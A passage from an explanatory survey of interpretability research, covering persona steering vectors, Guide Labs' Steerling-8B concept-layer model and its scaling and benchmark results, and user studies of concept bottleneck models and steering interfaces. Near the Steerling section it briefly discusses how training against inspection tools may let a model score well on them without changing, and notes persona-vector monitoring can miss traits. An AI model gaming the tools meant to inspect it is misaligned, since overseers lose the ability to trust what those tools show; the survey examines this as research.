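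That rise probably reflects weaker steering. The average of four perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of 0.5, and each style gets a quarter of the push it would get alone. Raising the strength would restore the styles but risk incoherence, and Subbiah and colleagues note that the strength would need retuning for each number of vectors.

Some traits combine better than others. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B. In 64 pairs both traits stayed strong, in 67 one dominated, and in 40 both dropped by more than 20 points. All 40 combined two traits that the model rarely shows without steering, such as sarcasm and hyperbole. Zeng and colleagues added both vectors at the highest strength they had tested, so some pairs may have failed because the combined steering was too strong.

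*PERSONA* (2026) reports more favourable results from steering a model with personality vectors and giving it a standard personality questionnaire. For most traits, scores rose almost in proportion to steering strength, with correlations above 0.9. Adding or subtracting vectors also had predictable effects. But answering a questionnaire is much easier than writing a coherent email in four styles at once.

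### Whether the vector is the trait

The sycophancy vector may not be the model's representation of sycophancy, but persona vectors do seem to capture something lasting. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors computed early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model.

Successful steering cannot identify one vector as the correct one for a trait. If a direction has no effect on later layers, adding any amount of it to a steering vector doesn't change the result, so many different vectors steer equally well. Zeng and colleagues also caution that a vector that works may not be a unique or complete representation of its trait.

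A vector can also affect more than one trait. When Grant and colleagues trained Qwen on sycophantic replies, adding the evil vector at strength 5 lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2. In the reverse experiment, the sycophancy vector at the same strength lowered evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. The experiment with the deleted training signal also showed that a model can become evil without any training pressure along the evil vector.

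Lee and colleagues' advice to name the model, the layer and the data therefore applies to persona vectors too, including when they are used for monitoring. A high projection is a reason to check what the model is writing, but a low one is weak evidence that the trait is absent, particularly in a long email or a role-play if the vector came from the ordinary assistant's short answers.

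## Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer

Researchers compute persona vectors after a model has finished training, so they can't be sure that the model relies on them. Another approach is to give a language model a vector for each concept during training and have it use those vectors to make predictions. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, did this with Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people can understand, and to its training data. Guide Labs also claims that the concepts reduce accuracy only slightly, and that the reduction does not grow as models get larger.

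### Concept bottlenecks for text

Steerling's closest forerunner is *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), in which Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues at the University of California San Diego built bottlenecks for classifying and generating text. For classification, ChatGPT wrote 208 to 476 concepts per dataset, such as "overpriced" for business reviews, and another model scored how well each text matched each concept. The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to reproduce these scores, and a sparse linear layer to predict the class from them.

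| Dataset | Bottleneck accuracy (percent) | With corrected concept scores (percent) | Black-box model (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.1 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| AG News (news stories) | 90.1 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| DBpedia (encyclopaedia entries) | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

The corrected version is within 0.6 points of the black-box model on every dataset. However, the correction uses each text's class label, setting a concept's training score to zero whenever ChatGPT wrote the concept for a different class. "Overpriced" belongs to the negative class, so its training score is zero for every positive review, even one that complains about the price. Like the majority-vote labels for birds, these training scores partly encode the class, which helps explain the gain.

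Sun and colleagues added a concept layer to Llama 3 8B for text generation. Its only concepts were each dataset's classes, which numbered between 2 and 14. These were far too few to determine the next word, so they added a side channel of unlabelled units. To keep concept information out of the side channel, they trained a classifier to detect the concepts there and trained the side channel to make the classifier fail. With this training, turning up a concept produced text of the intended class 76 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 21 to 69 percent without it.

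Sun and colleagues conclude that the writing was about as good as an ordinary fine-tuned model's. They measured the generated text's perplexity under an unmodified Llama 3, but perplexity is an unreliable guide to fluency. Perplexity nearly doubled on Yelp reviews, from 6.6 to 13.0, and fell slightly on DBpedia, from 41.5 to 37.6.

### A list of 33,732 concepts

A general language model needs far more than 14 concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Steerling, describes how Guide Labs drew up a list of concepts from the kind of text the model would learn from. A language model tagged each of 44 million short passages with 10 to 15 phrases, which gave 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the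 rest and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them topics, with about 80 for tone. A small network then labelled all 11 billion passages of the training text.

The labels are approximate. A language model rated the concepts this network chose for new passages, and the average rating was 2.94 on a scale where 3 means "moderately present" and 5 means central to the text. Madsen and colleagues counted any rating of 2 or more as a success.

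The researchers also tested whether the concepts make sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that are unusually common in passages labelled with it. Nine people tried to name the concepts from these lists without seeing the official names. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 percent of responses, were unsure in 27 percent, and found the words incoherent in 17 percent.

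Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the lists without knowing where each name came from. The official names, written by a language model, scored 3.98 out of 5 on average. Names written by other participants scored 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or less. The language model was at least as good as people at naming these word lists. But the words came from labelled training text, so the study supports the concept list and does not test whether Steerling's score for "tenancy law" tracks the presence of tenancy law in a text.

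### Splitting the last activation

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in, beginning with its most confident predictions rather than working strictly from left to right, then moves on to the next block. Its designers chose this approach partly because the model learns in training to treat a mask as missing information. This lets them estimate how much a word in the prompt mattered by comparing it with a mask, which ordinary language models aren't trained on.

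The concept layer comes after the last of the model's 32 transformer layers. From the final activation h, it computes a concept score between 0 and 1 for each of the 33,732 named concepts. It does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, whose meaning nobody specifies. Every concept has its own vector, and the layer multiplies each vector by its score and adds up the results:

h = named part + unnamed part + residual

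The residual is whatever the concepts don't account for, and is unrelated to the residual stream. The model then computes a number called a logit for each possible next token by multiplying h and the token's vector entry by entry and adding the results. A higher logit means a higher probability.

Suppose h is (3, 2) and the vector for the token "ballot" is (1, 0.4), so the logit is 3 + 0.8 = 3.8. The concept layer might split it like this:

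| Part | Score × vector | Contribution to h | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "State elections" | 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 |
| "Formal tone" | 0.5 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.2 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.5 × (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Residual | – | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.4 |
| Total | | (3, 2) | 3.8 |

Because the split is exact, setting the score for "state elections" to zero and leaving everything else unchanged, including the residual, lowers the logit by 1.8. This kind of explanation is faithful to the final step of the computation, which a probe cannot guarantee.

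But the split would be exact with any vectors, because the residual makes up the difference, so its exactness is not evidence that a concept is named correctly. If "state elections" had the meaningless vector (0, −1), its contribution would be −0.36, the residual's would rise to 2.56, and the total would still be 3.8.

The finished model also loses no information at this layer, since the parts always add up to h. In this respect Steerling resembles CBM-zero more than a strict bottleneck. Any loss of accuracy must come from the concept layer's effect on training or from the computation it uses up.

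More caution is needed with the announcement's claim that Guide Labs can trace an output to the training data that "drove" it. Madsen and colleagues state that their method only finds passages the model represents similarly, and they do not claim that those passages influenced the output.

### Training the concepts and limiting leakage

Steerling's main training objective adds four losses with equal weight. One is the usual loss for predicting masked tokens, and another compares the named scores with the concept labels. The labels say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model combines its scores for the masked tokens:

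score for the passage = 1 − (1 − score at token 1) × (1 − score at token 2) × …

Scores of 0.5 and 0.8 at two tokens combine to give 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The model can achieve a low loss by detecting the concept at a single token.

A reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the correctly labelled named concepts leave out of h, which keeps the residual small. An independence loss penalises correlations between the named and unnamed parts, so that the unnamed concepts don't duplicate the named ones. It detects only linear correlations, so more complicated overlaps can remain.

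To limit leakage into the named scores, Madsen and colleagues replaced these scores with the true labels during training, at first always and later half the time. The model cannot use information hidden in a score that has been replaced. In a test on a smaller model, phasing out the replacement completely did not affect accuracy, but it lowered the rating for how well the concept vectors matched their names from 3.7 out of 5 to about 2.6.

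No labels are available when people use the model, so Guide Labs phased out the replacement in a final stage of 150 billion tokens. This stage also deleted 30 percent of the residual at random, up from 10 percent, and limited each prediction to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. Without the replacement, the token loss could again push extra information into the named scores. Madsen and colleagues recognise this danger in general, but they don't report a direct test for it, like Almudévar and colleagues' hidden-attribute test on image models.

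### Whether the cost grows with scale

To find out how much accuracy the concept layer costs, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models. Two were ordinary left-to-right models, with and without the concept layer, and two were diffusion models, with and without it. The models had between about 10 million and 5 billion parameters, not counting the concept layer. For each computing budget C, the researchers estimated the lowest loss a family could reach, and then fitted

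lowest loss = a × C^α

A more negative α means the loss falls faster as computation grows. They also fitted a fuller formula with a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. The ranges in the table are 90 percent confidence intervals.

| Family | α | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
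| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that concepts shift these exponents by a small, fixed amount and do not impose a growing penalty. The company's summary, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), instead describes the result as the same slope with a small constant gap in loss. But the fitted slopes differ, and the confidence intervals for α do not overlap within each pair. Tenfold more computation lowers the loss of a left-to-right model by about 13 percent without concepts and 15 percent with them. Taken literally, the fits imply that models with concepts would eventually overtake those without.

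The technical report gives a more likely explanation. Every model has the same concept list, whatever its size, so the concept layer makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest models, but only 4 percent in Steerling and less than 1 percent in a model of frontier size. The smallest concept models therefore do unusually badly for their computing budget, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

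This explanation also weakens the evidence that the loss in accuracy stays fixed as models grow, because a handicap that shrinks could hide another that grows. The experiments make a steep loss unlikely within the range of model sizes they cover, but they can't show that the gap stays constant beyond it. Comparing models whose concept lists grow with their size would separate the two effects better.

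The planned budgets also span a narrower range than the report's "three orders of magnitude". They run from 6 × 10^18 to 3.1 × 10^20 operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling used 7.6 × 10^22, roughly 250 times the largest planned budget, but there is no matching model without concepts to compare it with.

The concept layer also changes the best way to divide a computing budget between parameters and data. For left-to-right models, the exponent relating the best model size to compute rose from 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) to 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698). Larger budgets should therefore go more towards parameters and less towards data than they would without the layer, although the fixed list may distort this exponent too.

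The fuller formula, fitted only to the small models, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. Steerling therefore gave the correct token about 10 percent less probability than predicted, on a geometric average. That is a reasonable forecast for a model so much larger than those used to fit the formula, and it would help anyone planning a larger concept model. It does not show what loss an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model would have had.

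### Benchmarks without a matching model

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems mentioned earlier. The computing figures come from Guide Labs.

| Model | Training computation relative to Steerling | MMLU (percent) | GSM8K (percent) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
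| Llama 2 7B | about 2× | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16× | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

The other models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 6 points, or 11 percent, behind them. On MMLU it trails Llama 3 8B by 19 points and beats random guessing by about half as much as Llama does.

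Steerling's average score is higher than Llama 2's and DeepSeek's only because of GSM8K. Its score on that test rose from 14.0 to 44.4 percent during the final training stage, which included a lot of mathematics. Without GSM8K, Steerling would average 52.9, compared with 54.0 for Llama 2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. LLaDA, another diffusion model and the closest in design, scored 10 points higher overall with only about twice as much computation.

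These figures can't show how much the concept layer reduces accuracy, because Guide Labs did not train an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without it. The other models differ from Steerling in data, training methods and amount of computation. Pretraining Steerling took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors, so a matching model would have been expensive. The small models in the scaling experiments are matched pairs, but the report compares their losses, not their benchmark scores.

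Training choices unrelated to the concept layer had a large effect on Steerling's accuracy. During pretraining, the average share of masked tokens rose to 80 percent, and the MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. The researchers later continued training for 10 billion tokens with two different masking schedules. MMLU reached 41.6 percent when the share varied evenly and 28.0 percent when it stayed around 80 percent. The pretraining data also contained little mathematics or code, which is another reason for the low scores.

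Further training to follow instructions did not close the gap. On a different set of six tests, the instruction-following version of Steerling averaged 33.6, ahead of Llama 2 at 27.9 but behind DeepSeek at 37.4. LLaDA, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 averaged between 51.7 and 55.4.

### Steering with built-in vectors

Every concept in Steerling already has a vector, so users don't have to collect contrasting texts before steering. They add the concept's vector to the activations of the tokens that are still masked, at a chosen layer and every later one. Madsen and colleagues adjust the strength for each concept so that the largest direct effect on any token's logit is the same for every concept.

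A vector added in this way passes through the remaining transformer layers before it reaches the concept layer. Those layers are nonlinear, so the concept layer's exact split of the logit does not predict the effect of steering. That effect has to be measured, as with any other steering vector.

The researchers measured steering with a method adapted from AxBench. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, a language model scored the steered text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

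| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After the final training stage, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

On the pretrained model, steering introduced the concept more strongly than prompting did, but prompting did better overall because it produced much better text. Steering had no effect at any strength for about a third of the concepts, and their scores in the concept layer stayed near zero. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to pretraining the model without added vectors.

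The developers therefore inserted four short steering phases into the final training stage, using about 400 million tokens of text with a concept label for each token. In these phases, they added a concept's vector to the tokens that express it. One loss trained the model to raise the concept's score in response, and another trained it to favour words typical of the concept.

To test the steering phases, Steerling-8B's developers ran a 10-billion-token version of the final stage with and without them. The phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189, mostly by improving the quality of the text. The average of five benchmarks stayed at about 52 percent. MMLU rose by 1.4 points and GSM8K fell by 1.6. Teaching a model to respond to steering therefore seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all, although this was a single pair of runs.

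Steering the final model scored 1.148, still slightly below the score from prompting the weaker pretrained model. Madsen and colleagues do not give a prompting score for the final model, so they have not shown that steering is better than prompting.

The harmonic means in the table are also inflated, because they combine the average concept score with the average quality score. Suppose half the replies express the concept but are unreadable, and the other half are fluent but off topic. Both averages are then 1, and so is their harmonic mean, even though every reply fails. Steering the final model scored 0.963 when the harmonic mean was computed for each reply and then averaged, as in AxBench.

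*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), an earlier company post, reports a different test, which did not compare steering with prompting. In 2,000 samples covering 100 concepts, steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen concludes that both scores remain high, but if the scale was the same as in the technical report, 0.783 is below the judge's mark for a weak or indirect mention of the concept.

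Nguyen also shows examples of adding and removing several concepts at once and calls this "concept algebra". These examples do not establish that combinations work reliably. Hewitt found that adding two vectors that each work can produce a vector with an unrelated effect, and Steerling's vectors also pass through non-linear layers.

Subtracting a concept's contribution from the logits suppresses the concept by making related words less likely, but it also raises the logit of any word whose vector points the opposite way. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic publishing, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract only the positive contributions, so the logits of other words don't change.

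### How much the named concepts explain

As evidence that the model's predictions depend on its concepts, Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 0.876. They compute it from the three parts of a logit, ignoring plus and minus signs:

concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

In the "ballot" example, the named concepts contribute 2.0, the unnamed concept 1.4 and the residual 0.4, so the concept contribution is 3.4/3.8, or 0.89. The named concepts alone account for 0.53. Steerling's 0.876 also includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, and the measure doesn't show how much each group contributes. A user who wants to know why the model chose a word could find that unnamed concepts make up most of the explanation.

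Ignoring the signs can also make the residual look less important than it is. If the named part contributes 5, the unnamed part −4 and the residual 1, the logit is 2 and the concept contribution is 0.9, even though removing the residual would halve the logit.

Guide Labs tried removing the residual in two ways. It reports that leaving the residual out of the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a residual, its loss was higher throughout training. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation from four options, was about 31 percent, compared with 36 percent for the model with a residual. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model without a residual lost nearly half of the margin over guessing. They decided that this drop in performance was too large.

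The two results are compatible, because a model may need the residual during training and depend on it less afterwards. Neither experiment removed the unnamed concepts. Removing them along with the residual would show what Steerling can do with named concepts alone, as in a strict bottleneck.

Another metric, the concept loss, is a poor measure of how well the model detects named concepts. Its reported value is 0.002, but a model that gave every concept the same small probability, whatever the text, would have a loss of about 0.0023. That loss is low because nearly all of the 33,732 labels are "absent": the network that labelled the training text assigned only about eight concepts to a passage.

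The announcement reports better evidence, an AUC of 96.2 percent for detecting named concepts in new text. If the labels for that text came from the network that labeled the training data, the AUC measures agreement with that network, even where the network is wrong.

Madsen and colleagues also checked which tokens each named concept makes most likely, and had a language model rate how well these tokens fit the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match with many unrelated tokens and 4 means a good match with minor noise. Many of the vectors therefore seem to roughly match their names, at least in their direct effect on word choice.

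All four of the report's interpretability metrics improved with computation in the small models, but they were harder to predict than the loss. One fit, based on total computation, predicted an independence loss of 2.16 for Steerling. The actual value was 1.55, which is better because a lower value means less overlap between the named and unnamed parts. A second fit, which treated model size and data separately, matched the small models more closely but predicted 0.62, much better than the actual value. After Steerling was trained to follow instructions, its independence loss rose to 2.86, so the two parts overlapped more.

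A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* argues that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Some AI safety researchers call training against the tools used to inspect a model "the most forbidden technique", because the model may learn to score well on the tool without changing in the way the tool is supposed to detect.

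In Steerling's last step, changing a concept score changes the logits by a known amount, so the objection, taken literally, is wrong about that step. But a score can affect the output without measuring the concept it is named after. The steering phases make it harder to judge whether a score measures its concept, because they train the score to rise whenever someone adds that concept's vector. A rising score during steering may therefore show only that this training worked.

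The concept layer also comes after all the transformer layers, when the model has already done most of its computation. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is understandable. If someone asks Steerling to multiply 17 by 24, the explanation might list "arithmetic" among the concepts behind the answer without showing how the model computed 408.

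## Two experiments on people deciding with concept models

An explanation made of concepts, like Steerling's, can be easy to read without helping anyone make a better decision. Simulated corrections can't show whether it helps. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on 705 people. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species.

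### Four levels of help

The researchers recruited native English speakers in the UK through an online platform and placed each person in one of four groups. The first group had no help, and the second saw only the model's answer. The third saw the answer and six concepts, each marked as present or absent. The fourth saw the same display but could also switch any concept on or off, which updated the model's answer.

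Three of the six concepts counted towards each answer. The email concepts that suggested fraud were a problem alert, time pressure and a request to open an attachment. Those that suggested a legitimate message were an update about an existing service, a businesslike tone and a request for a reply. The bird concepts that pointed to Le Conte's sparrow were a warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and plain sides, while those that pointed to the Savannah sparrow were a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest.

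Each participant judged ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly. Bogani and colleagues fixed this ratio so that everyone would see some of the model's mistakes. The resulting 80 percent accuracy was close to the sparrow model's 81.4 percent on test photographs but below the email model's 92.3 percent on its own test set, so the email model appeared less accurate in the experiment than it was. Participants got no feedback on their answers, and those who had the AI's help were told in the instructions that it could be wrong.

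The researchers meant the two tasks to be opposites. Most people have seen fraudulent emails but may disagree about whether a message has an "operational tone", whereas few people know Le Conte's sparrow but almost anyone can look for stripes on a bird's chest. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90 percent of the bird labels and 74 percent of the email labels.

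### Accuracy with and without help

The table shows the percentage of items that people classified correctly.

| Help | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows the model had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 | 74 |
| Model's answer | 81 | 79 | 85 |
| Answer and visible concepts | 83 | 82 | 90 |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83 | 83 | 89 |

On emails, all three kinds of help significantly improved accuracy, with no significant differences among them. Seeing the concepts seemed to protect people from the model's mistakes. On emails the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68 percent of the time, about as often as people without help, while those who saw only the model's answer were right 55 percent of the time. But each person judged only two such emails, and the difference was barely significant. People who could also change the concepts did not do significantly better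 than those who saw only the answer, which is odd if seeing the concepts helps people catch mistakes.

On sparrows, people in both concept conditions did significantly better than people without help, while people who saw only the model's answer did not. But neither concept condition was significantly better than the answer alone, so the study does not establish that the concepts caused the improvement.

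The whole benefit came from sparrows the model identified correctly. For those it misidentified, the overall figures imply that people were right about 70 percent of the time without help, 55 percent with the model's answer, 50 percent with visible concepts and 60 percent with changeable concepts. None of these differences was significant, though the gap between 70 and 50 came close. Perhaps a list of concepts helps people notice a model's mistakes in a subject they know but makes those mistakes more convincing in an unfamiliar one.

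How much the help improves people's accuracy therefore depends on how often the model is right. When the concepts were visible, people's accuracy rose about 16 points on sparrows the model got right and fell about 20 points on those it got wrong. At those rates, the help would stop improving overall accuracy if the model were right only about 55 percent of the time.

Someone who copied the model's answer every time would have scored 80 percent, only 3 points below the best groups. Much of the improvement over unaided judgement could therefore have come from following the model, with or without its concepts.

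### When people correct concepts

People who could change the concepts were more likely to change those the model had wrong than those it had right. On sparrows, they changed 33 percent of the wrong concepts and 5 percent of the right ones. On emails, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. They still left most of the wrong concepts unchanged, whereas simulated corrections can fix every error. About a third of the people in each study never changed anything.

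People classified sparrows correctly 88 percent of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79 percent of the time when they changed none. For emails, the figures were 82 and 83 percent. Bogani and colleagues think the tasks differed because the email concepts were vaguer and because of people's confidence in their own judgement.

Their supplementary results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that even perfect corrections could hardly have helped the email model. When the researchers replaced its concept scores with the dataset's labels, its accuracy rose by less than a point, to about 93 percent. The same change raised the sparrow model's accuracy from 81 to 100 percent because, as in the original bird experiments, the full set of labels identifies the species.

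The researchers also reworded the dataset's bird labels to make them clearer, but two of the new names describe different features. They trained one score on "brown crown" and presented it to participants as "crested head". Another, trained on the colour of the nape, became "warm-coloured eyebrow". A participant who looked for a crest and corrected the score was judging a different feature from the one it was trained on. The correction could still improve the model's answer, since both features counted towards the Savannah sparrow, so a helpful correction is not evidence that a score measures the concept it is named after.

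### Confidence and trust

Being able to change concepts made people somewhat more confident about sparrows. Their median confidence was 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3 for people without help. No other pair of conditions differed significantly. For emails, confidence was about the same in all four conditions.

Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly among the three groups with help. However, people who had changed at least one concept agreed less strongly that the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only its answer. On a seven-point scale, their median was 3.5 against 4 for emails, and 4 against 5 for sparrows. This was one of eight questions, and only a subgroup showed the difference. Lower trust may also have been reasonable, since these people had looked for the model's mistakes and it was wrong about one item in five.

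Bogani and colleagues also examined sparrows for which the model gave the right answer but got some concepts wrong. As the number of concept errors grew, people who could see the concepts but not change them seemed more likely to reject the right answer, while people who could also change them did not. The two trends differed significantly, but neither was significant on its own.

### When a benefit is likely

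Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models are most likely to help when people find the task hard, can easily identify the concepts and actively use the controls. The experiments can't separate the effects of task difficulty and concept clarity, because the sparrow task was less familiar and had clearer concepts. It was also the task in which corrections could fix the model's errors. A study of an unfamiliar task with vague concepts would help distinguish these explanations.

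The evidence for active use comes mainly from an analysis that left out the 30 of 86 people who never changed a sparrow concept. Excluding them raised accuracy in that condition from 83 to 86 percent, significantly above the 79 percent for people shown only the model's answer. But this compares only the people who chose to engage in one group with everyone in the other, which probably included less motivated people.

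The researchers reply that motivation is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement on emails. Their tables weaken this reply, because they show an improvement on emails too, though a smaller one. The exclusion raised the odds of a right answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times the odds without help on emails, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times on sparrows.

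They also attribute the sparrow improvement mainly to people better resisting the model's errors, since accuracy rose from 60 to 65 percent on birds the model got wrong and only from 89 to 91 percent on the rest. But the model got four times as many birds right as wrong, so the smaller rise added about 1.6 points to overall accuracy and the larger one only 1 point.

A different exclusion affects the comparison with unaided people. The researchers dropped 209 of the 551 participants in the sparrow study, most of them for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 were in the group without help. Those who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the help look less useful than it was. After the first 400 people, the researchers also stopped assigning everyone at random in order to fill that group, though an analysis of those 400 alone gave the same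 results.

The researchers made the email task less realistic by removing senders' addresses and replacing the names of people and companies. They did this because a suspicious address would have let participants ignore the concepts. Outside the experiment, people would see the address, so the model's concepts might help them less.

### How many concepts people can use

The researchers limited the list to six concepts to keep the task manageable. They drew on *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which tested longer lists on 125 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of places such as bedrooms and ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present. The interface computed a score for each of four scene types from these ticks, and the type with the highest score counted as a prediction of the model's answer. Another group saw example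 images for each scene type instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised (percent) | Model's answer predicted (percent) | Median seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Example images | – | 60.0 | 11.6 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which ticking the correct concepts would produce the model's answer. Someone who recognised every concept correctly would therefore have scored 100 percent, but mistakes in recognising concepts lowered scores by about 35 points even with the shortest list. People predicted the model's answer barely better with concepts than with example images, and took longer.

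Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing how many of the model's answers each could explain. Eighty-two percent preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 percent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, but this reflects participants' preferences more than their performance. Predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody tried the task with 64. The clearest drawbacks of a longer list were that participants took nearly three times as long and missed more concepts.

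Many concept models exceed this limit, including the original bird bottleneck and the AnyBottle model for skin lesions. Designers could show only the concepts that matter most for a given prediction, but people could not then correct errors in the hidden ones.

### Clinicians

Doctors might use concepts better than lay people because they already know what the terms mean. For *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise to diagnose ten skin images each. The clinicians received a second opinion from a bottleneck model with 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and could adjust its concept scores with sliders. Half of the clinicians also saw maps of the image regions that had influenced each score.

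The model was right about seven of the ten images, and the clinicians were right 78 percent of the time. The seven clinicians who changed at least one concept score were about as accurate as the five who changed none (78.6 against 78.0 percent), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes generally brought the concept scores closer to the dataset's labels, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve.

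Clinicians agreed with the model in 82 percent of the 88 cases where they changed nothing. In the 32 cases where they changed something, they agreed with its original diagnosis 66 percent of the time, close to the model's accuracy of 70 percent. Furby and colleagues conclude that making corrections helped clinicians trust the model appropriately. Distrust could also have led to the corrections, since a clinician who already doubts a diagnosis has more reason to adjust the scores behind it.

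No clinicians in the study worked without help, and none saw only the model's diagnosis, so the study can't show whether the model improved their decisions or whether the concepts contributed anything.

Furby and colleagues did include an answer-only group in a second experiment, in which 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a model. Each group had only 13 people. Showing people the concepts raised the share of good moves from 84.6 to 91.0 percent with an accurate model, and from 78.1 to 81.4 percent with a less accurate one. As in the sparrow study, letting people change the concepts did not significantly improve the results further.

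Other work with clinicians has looked at different outcomes. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) studied an AI that explains its diagnoses through named features of a lesion. According to its title, the explanations increased clinicians' trust and confidence, but people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. *ReCAP* (2026) presents a newer concept-based method for diagnosis and leaves testing its explanations with clinicians to future work.

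### People using steering vectors

There seems to be no comparable experiment in which people make decisions that have right answers, with and without a control that applies steering vectors. In the closest studies, participants adjust a model's style or recommendations, and researchers measure their effort and satisfaction.

In *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), 16 people revised short texts by typing instructions or by moving sliders. To create the sliders, the system samples 30 replies to the same prompt and finds the directions in which the replies' activations vary most. A language model then names each direction, for example "formality" or "urgency".

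People took an average of 3.2 minutes per text with sliders and 5.7 with typed instructions, and rated the effort at 2 with sliders and 6 with typed instructions on a seven-point scale. They felt equally successful with both methods. Nine people felt more in control with the sliders and seven with typed instructions, and they split evenly on which they would use for their own writing. They were unsure whether each slider changed only what its label described.

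Mallavarapu and Gu did not have independent readers judge the finished texts. This gap is important because a slider at its highest setting adds a vector 1.5 times as long as the activation itself, and steering that strong could damage the writing in ways its author overlooks.

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with three ways of setting a steering strength. Fourteen people asked a chatbot for gift ideas, restaurants, recipes and travel plans. The correlation between their stated preferences and the chatbot's replies was 0.46 with a slider, compared with 0.11 for prompting alone. It was highest, at 0.59, when people first chose between sample replies to calibrate the strength. But in that version the steering strength had almost no correlation with the replies, so steering probably does not explain the match. One person's calibration mistakenly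 settled on cheap gifts, so they had to keep asking for more luxurious ones. None of the steering methods significantly improved people's satisfaction or sense of control.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a steering interface that displays a chatbot's inferences about its user, such as the user's gender, and lets the user change them.

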